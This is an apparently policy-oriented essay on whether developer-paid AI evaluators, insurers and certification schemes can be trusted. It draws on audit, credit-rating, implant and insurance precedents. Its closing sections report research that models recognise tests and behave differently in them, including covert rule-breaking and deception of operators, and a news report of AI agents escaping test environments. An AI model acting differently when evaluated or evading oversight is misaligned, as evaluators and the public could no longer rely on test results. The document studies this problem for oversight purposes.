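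The reform cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (nine of 42 in the first year, 15 of 34 in the second), and the same firm reported higher pollution when it worked under the reform, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. This is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, whatever their incentives. But some misreporting continued under the reform, with auditors placing 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

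A survey about six months after the last audit found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

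The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because the board mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity and water in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at plants the board was likely to punish.

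### What the Gujarat design can and cannot credit

Every plant in the reformed group got all four parts of the package, so the experiment supports them together but can't show how much of the gain came from each: assigning auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, the central fund, the re-checks, or the accuracy bonus. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A central fund does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

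There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and re-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. But no comparison group received the rest of the reform without the bonus, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked were also more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected inspections there too. If so, re-checking improves reports even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Higher pay alone probably doesn't, because firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income all along but reported honestly only where the new rules applied.

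Lawmakers regulating AI may copy only the cheapest part of the package. If a state paid evaluators from a public fund but let developers choose them and had nobody re-check the tests, it could not cite the Gujarat result as support. Re-checking an AI evaluation would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could return to the same chimney within days. A second team would need the same version of the system and the same access as the first.

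### Bond ratings before and after the borrowers paid

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies originally charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in July 1974. During those four years, the two agencies often rated the same bond, but only Moody's charged the borrower.

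Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the borrower's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that a general change in the bond market caused the increase. S&P raised its ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for issuers with more to gain from a better rating.

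The main reply is that borrowers who pay an agency may also tell it more. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that a contract with the borrower should give the agency better access to information the public can't see. Bonsall found that after agencies began charging borrowers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's higher ratings reflected better information.

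Better information alone seems unlikely to explain the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, but it could. The companies with the most to gain from a better rating may also have had the most to reveal, so a rating could be both more favorable and better informed. The same could happen with AI evaluations, since a developer may open its records more readily to a firm it chose than to one it didn't, and an evaluator with poor access can miss faults however independent it is.

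Later comparisons show that the payer alone doesn't determine quality. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compares three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also benefit from favourable ratings, for example when they already own the bond. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

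Rules about when and how the fee is paid leave most of this unchanged. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required issuers to pay the rating agencies upfront. Issuers could no longer withhold the fee until they saw the rating, but they could still take their next bond to another agency.

### PIP, TÜV Rheinland and the courts

The case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how long an outside certifier can miss a fraud. PIP needed an audit of its quality system to get the European mark, and it appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). The cheap gel made the implants rupture more easily. PIP sold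 nearly half a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84% of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026).

PIP became insolvent, so injured women sued the certifier. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* noted, while the German litigation was still open, that every German court that had dealt with the implants had ruled in TÜV's favour. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German claimant, had received her implants in 2008 and later had them removed. A court in Frankenthal found in 2013 that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to the law firm CMS. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the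 EU's highest court what a notified body was legally required to do.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to do more once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court considered the notified body's role to be intended to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether a patient could sue the body directly.

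French judges continued to hold TÜV responsible. The news agency EFE reports that France's Court of Cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023 because the company had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court ordered final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each for 371 women, 341 of them British. French courts had previously ordered only advances. The women's lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

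The PIP case is stronger evidence about diligence than about payment. The French judges faulted TÜV for what it failed to check, which doesn't show that it went easy on PIP to keep a client. A certifier paid from a public fund might have missed the same fraud if it made no surprise visits and never opened an implant. The case does show why it matters how much weight the law gives a certificate. If TÜV's certificate had been conclusive proof that the implants met the standard, even against evidence of fraud, women with the implants would have struggled to prove their cases against PIP itself.

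### Can reputation, liability and inspection keep a paid auditor honest?

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on the results every day. An auditor known for approving false accounts would soon be useless to honest clients. In a Penn State article on a later co-authored paper, Bonsall says that rating agencies likewise act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain. Manufacturers also pay private laboratories to test their products, and the safety mark of one laboratory, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year. Accreditation bodies certify that such laboratories are competent, and European authorities spot-check goods and order recalls.

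Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be accurate. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But nearly three in ten readings under the old rules were still false, so the premium was too small or too rare to prevent widespread misreporting. An auditor's reputation for accuracy protects the public only if clients want a strict auditor, and the owner of a plant that exceeds the limit does not want one.

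Professional duties don't remove the pressure either. At Boeing, some employees certified the company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In the appendices to their paper, Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these representatives reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. As Boeing's own staff, they were probably under more pressure than an outside firm would be.

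Liability gives an evaluator a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on its clients' preferences. It also gives injured people somebody to sue when the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had. But the Toulon court ordered final compensation almost 16 years after the scandal broke, and the first German judgments went against the claimants. A large award might bankrupt an evaluator with 30 employees. If the statute also makes the evaluator's favourable report a defence for the developer, an injured person could be left with a claim only against a firm that can't pay.

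There is better evidence for inspecting the auditors. In the United States, inspection grew out of the Enron scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit put the consulting fees at risk as well as the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services an auditor may sell to its audit clients and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which investigates audit firms and can fine them. Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of it. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the limits on other services seemed to be working, but the conflict of interest remained at the rating agencies. In 2015 Moody's earned $1.2 billion from other services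 on top of $2.3 billion from ratings.

Brundage and colleagues report that the board's inspections have repeatedly found poor attention to detail and auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems. Inspectors therefore catch bad work, but these findings don't measure how much worse the audits would be without inspection. The Gujarat re-checks come closer to measuring that, because they compared the auditor's reading with a second reading of the same thing. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Financial audit is therefore a good reason to believe that a developer's payment needn't make a report unreliable, provided that somebody with power over the evaluator regularly inspects its work. AI evaluation has no such inspector yet. As part of public oversight,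 Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body on the American accounting model that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

### The terms AI evaluators work under

Developers and philanthropists fund most private AI evaluators, under contracts the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a system, often get only days, and rarely if ever see the training data or the model's internal workings. They also report that companies often refuse to promise not to train their models on the evaluator's test questions. Such training could inflate the model's scores on later tests.

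Some evaluators, including METR and Irregular, have published details of particular tests. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and the public usually can't tell whether they are allowed to discuss their work. Under a more open arrangement, METR once read a company's unredacted safety document and was free to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A court would learn more from an evaluator with that freedom than from one that needs permission to speak.

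Brundage and colleagues say evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models, though they don't report a case in which an evaluator changed its conclusions. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on testing the most advanced systems, with perhaps 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The small size of the field makes the pressure stronger, because evaluators serve a handful of developers and losing one may mean losing a large part of their work. For now, developers also have few firms to choose from, which limits their ability to shop for a lenient evaluator, but this limit will weaken as the market grows.

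In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards, and it has issued a first statement. Common contract terms would help a small evaluator refuse to let a developer suppress its findings, because other evaluators would refuse too.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could run a funding pool. Large customers in sensitive sectors, such as Allen's hospital, could pay for tests of the systems they buy. The industry could also pay a levy, administered by a trade body or an independent organisation, and they think even a small one could support many more evaluators. They find payment by insurers or regulators the most promising because it rewards accuracy more than pleasing the client. They recommend no model, however,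 because evidence on the alternatives is so limited.

How well these options would work depends on details the list leaves open. With a regulator's pool, the evaluator no longer depends on the developer for money, but if the developer still picks the firm, it can keep choosing lenient ones. Gujarat combined its central fund with assignment by lottery. If a trade body ran a levy, evaluators would depend on developers as a group, which may be worse if the developers all dislike the same kind of test. A hospital that pays for an evaluation has reason to want accurate results about its own patients, but much less reason to care what happens to someone like Allen, who is not its patient but whose records it can see.

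None of these payment arrangements gives an evaluator access to the developer's next model. Guaranteeing that access would take a rule or contract that applies whatever the evaluator finds. Brundage and colleagues also propose that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent developers from shopping for favourable evaluators, and that staff wait before moving between developers and evaluators. A legislature could require all of this while developers still pay for evaluations, without first settling who should pay.

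## Does choosing the evaluator with an insurer or customer solve the problem?

In Ruth Allen's case the insurer and the hospital had to agree on the evaluator, so the developer could not choose the most lenient firm on its own. Joint selection should make a report somewhat more reliable, but only to the extent that the other parties lose something when the report is wrong. Insurers often cap or exclude losses caused by AI, and the hospital has little at stake when the agent injures a woman who is not its patient. A law that made favourable reports conclusive against outsiders would weaken the arrangement further by freeing the insurer from the claims that make it care about accuracy.

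### Why an insurer and a customer might keep the developer honest

A developer gains from a favorable report whether or not it is right, at least until something goes wrong. An insurer covers accidents for a fixed premium, so if a favorable report wrongly persuades it that the agent is safe, it charges too little and loses money. The hospital will use the agent on its own patients and has to deal with the mistakes. An evaluator that needs the approval of all three cannot win the work by pleasing the developer alone, so the firm they agree on should be more trustworthy than one the developer picks itself.

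That conclusion holds only if the insurer pays for the harm and the hospital cares about the people at risk. Both must also be willing to damage their relationship with the developer over a bad result. And the insurer must want the report itself to be accurate, which is different from wanting accurate information for its own use.

### Weil's plan to make insurers the verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes more than joint selection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance and would give insurers the job that current bills give to IVOs. The insurer could assess the developer with its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, which would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage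 and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires officials to judge which models are safe. The developer would get no immunity in exchange.

Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813, which he described as a shield against liability, had failed. The governor signed a version without the shield six weeks later. Weil's objection to shields still applies. He argues that a developer with a shield does only what earns it, while one without a shield has reason to reduce risk by any means worth the cost.

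His main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which supporters of IVOs also cite. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, when electricity was a new and dangerous technology. Fire insurers backed the bureau because they lost money when buildings burned. Today manufacturers pay for UL's tests, which looks like the conflict of interest AI evaluators face. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they insist on safety. The dangers of advanced AI more often fall on people who didn't buy it.

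Car insurance is the better parallel for Allen, because pedestrians have no say in which cars other people drive, just as Allen had no say in which agent the hospital bought. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when a driver hits someone. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things.

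Neither example quite matches joint selection. Fire insurers covered buildings and backed tests of equipment made by other companies. Car insurers cover drivers and rate manufacturers' cars, so they don't lose a client when they give a harsh rating. The insurer in Allen's case covers the developer it helps examine, and a harsh report may send that developer to a competitor. A closer AI equivalent of the IIHS would be a testing institute funded by insurers of hospitals that use AI.

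Insurers have sometimes inspected their own clients with good results. Weil mentions boilers, where insurers built the inspection system, and aviation, where they made cover depend on the condition of the aircraft and the pilot's qualifications. He adds that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not enough. The law also has to require cover, the insured company has to keep part of each loss, and the insurer needs enough capital to pay claims.

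Weil also accepts that insurance cannot deal with the worst catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Since the insurer would go bankrupt long before it paid in full, its premium would hardly reflect the danger, and it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he wants public oversight, and possibly a rule that every leading developer must pay a share of the cost if one of them causes a catastrophe. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and answer in court for false ones.

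### An insurer can save money without making anyone safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells a certification linked to insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, although AIUC did not fund the research. He supports compulsory insurance for leading AI developers, which makes his account of where insurance fails more persuasive.

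Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful because the insurer covers its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout finds that they are most likely to do so when the possible losses are huge, the victims are not the firm's customers, and the insurer specialises in the risk or belongs to the firms it covers. Pollution studies fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as leaking storage tanks, but it had a weak effect on small, frequent pollution or made it worse. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. One patient's internal bleeding is a small loss by that measure, although she was not the developer's customer.

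A liability insurer pays when the law holds its client responsible, so it can save money either by preventing injuries or by helping the client escape responsibility for them. It will tend to do whichever is cheaper. Trout cites research that found employment insurers coached companies more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating their staff well, and cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information.

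An insurer could therefore know about a flaw in the hospital agent and still prefer a report that hid it. Its own engineers might test the agent on identical names, see it fail and raise the premium to reflect the risk. The jointly chosen evaluator would leave that test out and publish a favourable report that misled everyone else. After the accident, the insurer would side with the developer, since it pays if Allen wins. Weil's disclosure rule would help because Allen's lawyer could compare the insurer's private assessment with the report.

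### What the policy covers

How much an insurer cares about a fault depends on how much of the loss it would pay. Suppose the insurer sees a one in 20 chance that, in the coming year, the agent will confuse two patients and cause an injury worth $2 million. Someone with evidence like Allen's would win a claim four times out of five. Testing the agent on patients with identical names and repairing the fault would cost $60,000. If the policy covers the full $2 million, the insurer's expected payout is $80,000, excluding legal fees, so it should insist on the test or offer a discount to get it.

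A lower coverage limit reverses the insurer's decision to pay for the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a set of cyber policies worth $5 million might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. At that limit, the insurer's expected cost for the fault falls to $20,000, so a $60,000 test would cost more than it could save the insurer. The developer still owes whatever exceeds the limit, as the research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out. A developer with plenty of assets and a long-term outlook would pay for the test instead. Trout gives several reasons why it might not, including too few assets to lose, pressure to beat competitors to market, and founders who are too optimistic about their own products.

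Some insurers would pay nothing. *The coverage gap*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and advertising claims. If the developer's policy contained that form, the insurer could probably refuse to pay for Allen's bleeding. The insurer could still help choose the evaluator because it covered other losses, and the developer could still advertise the evaluator as its insurer's choice.

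The insurer might even belong to the developer. Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent, and Trout expects the largest AI firms to do this if an insurance mandate allows it. A developer that chose its evaluator with its captive would be choosing alone. Trout would not let such captives satisfy the mandate.

A decision-maker who wants to give credit for joint selection therefore needs to read the policy. Jurors may not see it, because Federal Rule of Evidence 411, which the memo on mandatory insurance discusses, bars the use of liability insurance to prove negligence. A judge may still admit it for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased.

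### What the hospital notices

The mix-up that injured Allen also left the hospital's own patient Ruth Allen without her blood thinner, so the hospital had some reason to want identical names tested. But it would probably learn about her missing prescription from a phone call and could send a new one that afternoon. The other woman bled while under the care of doctors unconnected to the hospital, which might never hear of her unless she sued it as well.

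Trout's review of the economic research supports this distinction. When a product hurts the people who buy it, customers put pressure on the manufacturer, and insurers have less to add. When it hurts strangers, customers do little and liability matters more. In principle, the two co-selectors could complement each other, with the hospital looking out for its patients and the insurer looking out for everyone else, though only because outsiders can sue.

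Customers may also want the agent approved. A hospital that has already planned its staffing around automatic renewals would not welcome a second round of tests. The company that runs a system also worries about its own losses, such as a leak of its data or a promise a chatbot made in its name, and will press for tests of those first.

### Competition and the one-year policy

Insurers also compete for clients. Trout expects that, in a new line of business, they may charge too little to win market share and collect data on losses, then adjust as claims come in. He found evidence of this practice in cyber insurance. The memo on mandatory insurance adds that insurers who lack detailed information sort companies into broad groups, so an AI lab that tests its models thoroughly may pay the same premium as one that doesn't, and thereby subsidise it.

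Weil treats yearly renewal as a strength because the insurer can reassess a developer whose models change every few months, and a new training run or a release of the model's weights would trigger a fresh review. But yearly renewal also shortens the period for which the insurer needs the report to be right. Many policies are claims-made, meaning they cover only claims brought while the policy, or an agreed extension, is in force. Allen fell ill eight months after the report, so her claim might just fall within the year. If the harm had taken five years to appear, the insurer that helped choose the evaluator could have already left the market.

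Nuclear plant operators have to buy some of their legally required insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on it. The insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases each premium partly on what the inspectors find. But the industry already had liability cover from this insurer when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Trout thinks the inspections were a serious effort and that nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without them. He has more confidence in the later arrangement, in which operators set up their own inspection body and a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that required them to belong to that body.

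For AI, he recommends compulsory insurance of $2 billion or more, limited to catastrophic risks and a few leading developers, and ideally from one mutual that those developers jointly own. A single mutual would keep developers from shopping for a lenient insurer, but the scheme would not cover accidents like Allen's.

### What insurers and testing firms do now

Several insurers are taking on AI risk while others retreat from it. Munich Re, a German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists AXA XL and the specialist Armilla among the other sellers of AI cover. It also reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies. A new Cowbell policy,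 due on 1 January 2027, will cover small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents and may extend to bodily injury claims, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before it agrees to cover it. Under this argument, that is a good sign, because the company deciding whether to take on the risk runs the test. But Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla avoids anything related to medical diagnostics. Renewing prescriptions is close enough to diagnosis that the developer in Allen's case might have struggled to find a specialist insurer.

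AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025, is the closest thing to a joint arrangement. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea with crash testing in an interview with Fortune (2025): "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". The voice software company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures to earn the certificate, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), and insurers then offered a policy for its agents. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, says that AIUC-1 requires fresh tests at least every quarter. Quarterly tests are an advantage over a single report, since Allen's agent ran for eight months on one test.

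The division of work is less reassuring, because the firm that helps a developer prepare also tests the result. Schellman, an audit firm accredited to certify companies under AIUC-1, explains that AIUC helps the developer close gaps in its practices and then runs the technical tests, before Schellman carries out the final audit as an independent assessor. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC's seed investors included Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. The accredited auditors also have clients to please. Schellman's chief executive, for example, praised the rigour of Fieldguide's testing in the press release announcing Fieldguide's own certificate.

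According to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC and Schellman, insurance-backed testing gives the tester "skin in the game". That is true of AIUC only if it shares the losses. In its ElevenLabs announcement, AIUC credits the cover to "leading insurers", and the podcast notes mention Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. If those insurers pay every claim, AIUC would lose future business with them after a bad test, but none of its own capital.

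### How often does joint selection happen?

There seems to be no published count of how often developers choose an evaluator jointly with their insurer or a customer, and the best documented schemes don't involve a joint choice. A company seeking AIUC-1 certification must use an accredited auditor, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, but it can choose among several. Besides Schellman, the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation, and the British standards body BSI also offers certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The insurers have accepted the standard, but the developer picks the auditor. At Armilla, the insurer does the testing itself.

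Customers have influence mainly over the standard. Sensiba says that more than 250 heads of corporate security back AIUC-1. Their support gives large buyers a say in what the tests cover, but it doesn't let the hospital help choose who examines the agent it is about to buy.

An approved list helps somewhat by keeping out the worst evaluators. But auditors on the list still compete for the developer's fee, so they face some pressure to be lenient, though less than they would without a list. The joint choice in Allen's case is therefore stricter than anything these schemes require, and courts have no record of results to judge it by.

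### What happens if the report bars Allen's claim

The insurer in the example had a reason to pay for the $60,000 test because it expected to lose $80,000 without it. That figure assumed the report was only relevant evidence. Suppose a favourable report instead created a presumption that shifted the burden of persuasion, and this cut a claimant's chance of winning from four in five to one in two. The insurer's expected loss would fall to $50,000, and the test would no longer be worth its price. If the report were conclusive, the claimant would always lose and the insurer would expect to pay nothing. Patients would face the same risk in all three cases, an average of $100,000 in injuries a year.

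Making evaluations conclusive would also change which evaluator the insurer preferred. A pass would save the insurer the whole $80,000, whether or not the agent deserved to pass. A thorough evaluator might find the fault and leave the insurer exposed until somebody spent $60,000 on a repair, while a lenient one would provide the same protection without the repair. The insurer would then want what the developer wants, so giving it a say in choosing the evaluator would no longer act as a check on the developer. Trout warns that insurers will use legal manoeuvres when they cost less than preventing harm, and a conclusive report would be about the cheapest manoeuvre available.

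The insurer would still have some reason to want a thorough test, because it would pay for accidents in states without the rule and for claims that fell under an exception, such as one for developers who hid known faults. If only one state made reports conclusive, it would be relying on insurers' liability for sales in other states to keep its evaluators honest. The insurers' incentive would weaken as more states adopted the rule.

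Binding the insurer, by contrast, gives it a strong reason to get the test right beforehand. If it agreed to accept the report as final between itself and the developer, while Allen stayed free to sue, it could not refuse to pay her on the ground that the evaluator had been wrong. The contract can therefore make the report final for the parties who chose the evaluator without weakening their incentive to get the test right, as long as the people they did not consult can still prove that the agent failed.

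## How much can a favourable report prove about an AI system?

Even if the evaluator in Ruth Allen's case was honest and had no reason to please the developer, its report would leave considerable doubt, because the evaluator tested the agent briefly, in a simulated hospital, on cases it had thought of in advance. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends mainly on how often the same evaluator would pass an unsafe system. A report on one system can't show that rate, and there are several reasons to fear it is high.

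### What 998 passes out of 1,000 establish

The agent scored 998 out of 1,000, above the required 995, but chance could explain the margin. An agent that just missed the standard, averaging slightly more than five failures per 1,000 cases, would score 998 or higher about one time in eight. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

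This arithmetic applies only to cases like those in the test, which all had misspelt names or missing birth dates. A random sample of 1,000 renewals from the hospital's real work might also have missed a rare fault. If the agent handles 20,000 renewals a month and 14 involve patients with identical names and birth dates, such a sample would contain none of those 14 about half the time. To find a rare fault, an evaluator has to suspect it or run a very large test.

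OpenAI accepts that its tests can't cover every situation its models will face. In a post on testing whether models behave as intended, it said it wants to know how they will act in "far more situations than we can ever test", according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report. The same report says that what auditors find when they look for bad behaviour depends on their methods, access and resources, and doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

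An unfavourable report can therefore prove more than a favourable one. Three failures on identical names would have been enough to show that the agent had a fault, but no number of successes on other names could show that it had none. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors reviewers find in developers' safety arguments. A court can make the same mistake if it reads "we found no evidence that the agent confuses patients" as "the agent does not confuse patients".

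### What the evaluator gets to see

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as an ordinary user can. If Allen's agent matched patients only by name and date of birth, an engineer who could read its code might have predicted her accident in an afternoon, while a black-box evaluator had to guess that identical names would be a problem.

Leading evaluators get somewhat more access. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risks and told METR about some internal incidents. METR still said it could not settle one of the most important questions, whether training was teaching models to evade monitoring, without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

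OpenAI began to widen assessors' access in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Depending on the project, assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems.

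Even so, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which at least helps a court see what evidence is missing. But these are pilots at one very large company, and a firm selling prescription software to hospitals is unlikely to get or offer similar terms soon.

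### Testing one set-up and using another

The simulated hospital kept only its own patients' records, while the real one shared records with neighbouring clinics. The evaluator could have tested the agent perfectly and still missed the accident, because the simulation did not include the other Ruth Allen.

Brundage and colleagues describe several versions of this problem. A developer usually runs many models and variants at once, so the evaluator may examine the best-behaved one. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a plain chat may carry them out in pieces once it can use other software. A new instruction, a looser filter or an extra data source can also change the system's behaviour even though the underlying model is the same.

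Small differences in wording can also have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute's scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. An Anthropic paper of November 2026, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

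Systems also change after they are tested. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the test can become misleading within days or weeks, and that most developers update their systems without having the evaluator test them again. They want each report to list the conditions on which its findings depend and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If the developer updated the hospital agent's model in the eight months before the accident, or the hospital joined the shared record system after the test, the report described a set-up that no longer existed by the time of the accident.

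### Systems that behave differently in a test

A capable model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a simulated hospital where every patient has a misspelt name or no birth date. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a test's appearance has become one of the inputs that shape a model's behaviour, and they stress that they don't mean awareness in any philosophical sense.

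Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, based on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese developers' models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

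Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, which shows how well they can recognise a test when prompted. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models without asking them, and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research.

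OpenAI and Apollo Research found that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it covertly broke rules more often, and when they introduced reasoning about being tested, it did so less often. Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of some evaluations.

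Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could turn a pass into a fail. An evaluator finds that a model deceives its operators in 5% of test runs, and the standard allows up to 10%. If the model deceives them 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, far above the limit. Running the same test more times would only measure the 5% more precisely. The evaluator has to compare behaviour in test-like and realistic settings, and for some tasks no realistic version exists. This problem can undermine a finding about how rarely a model does something harmful, but not a finding that it can do it, because the model did so at least once.

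Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. РБК-Украина reports that in OpenAI's research, models that reasoned a lot about tests heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases.

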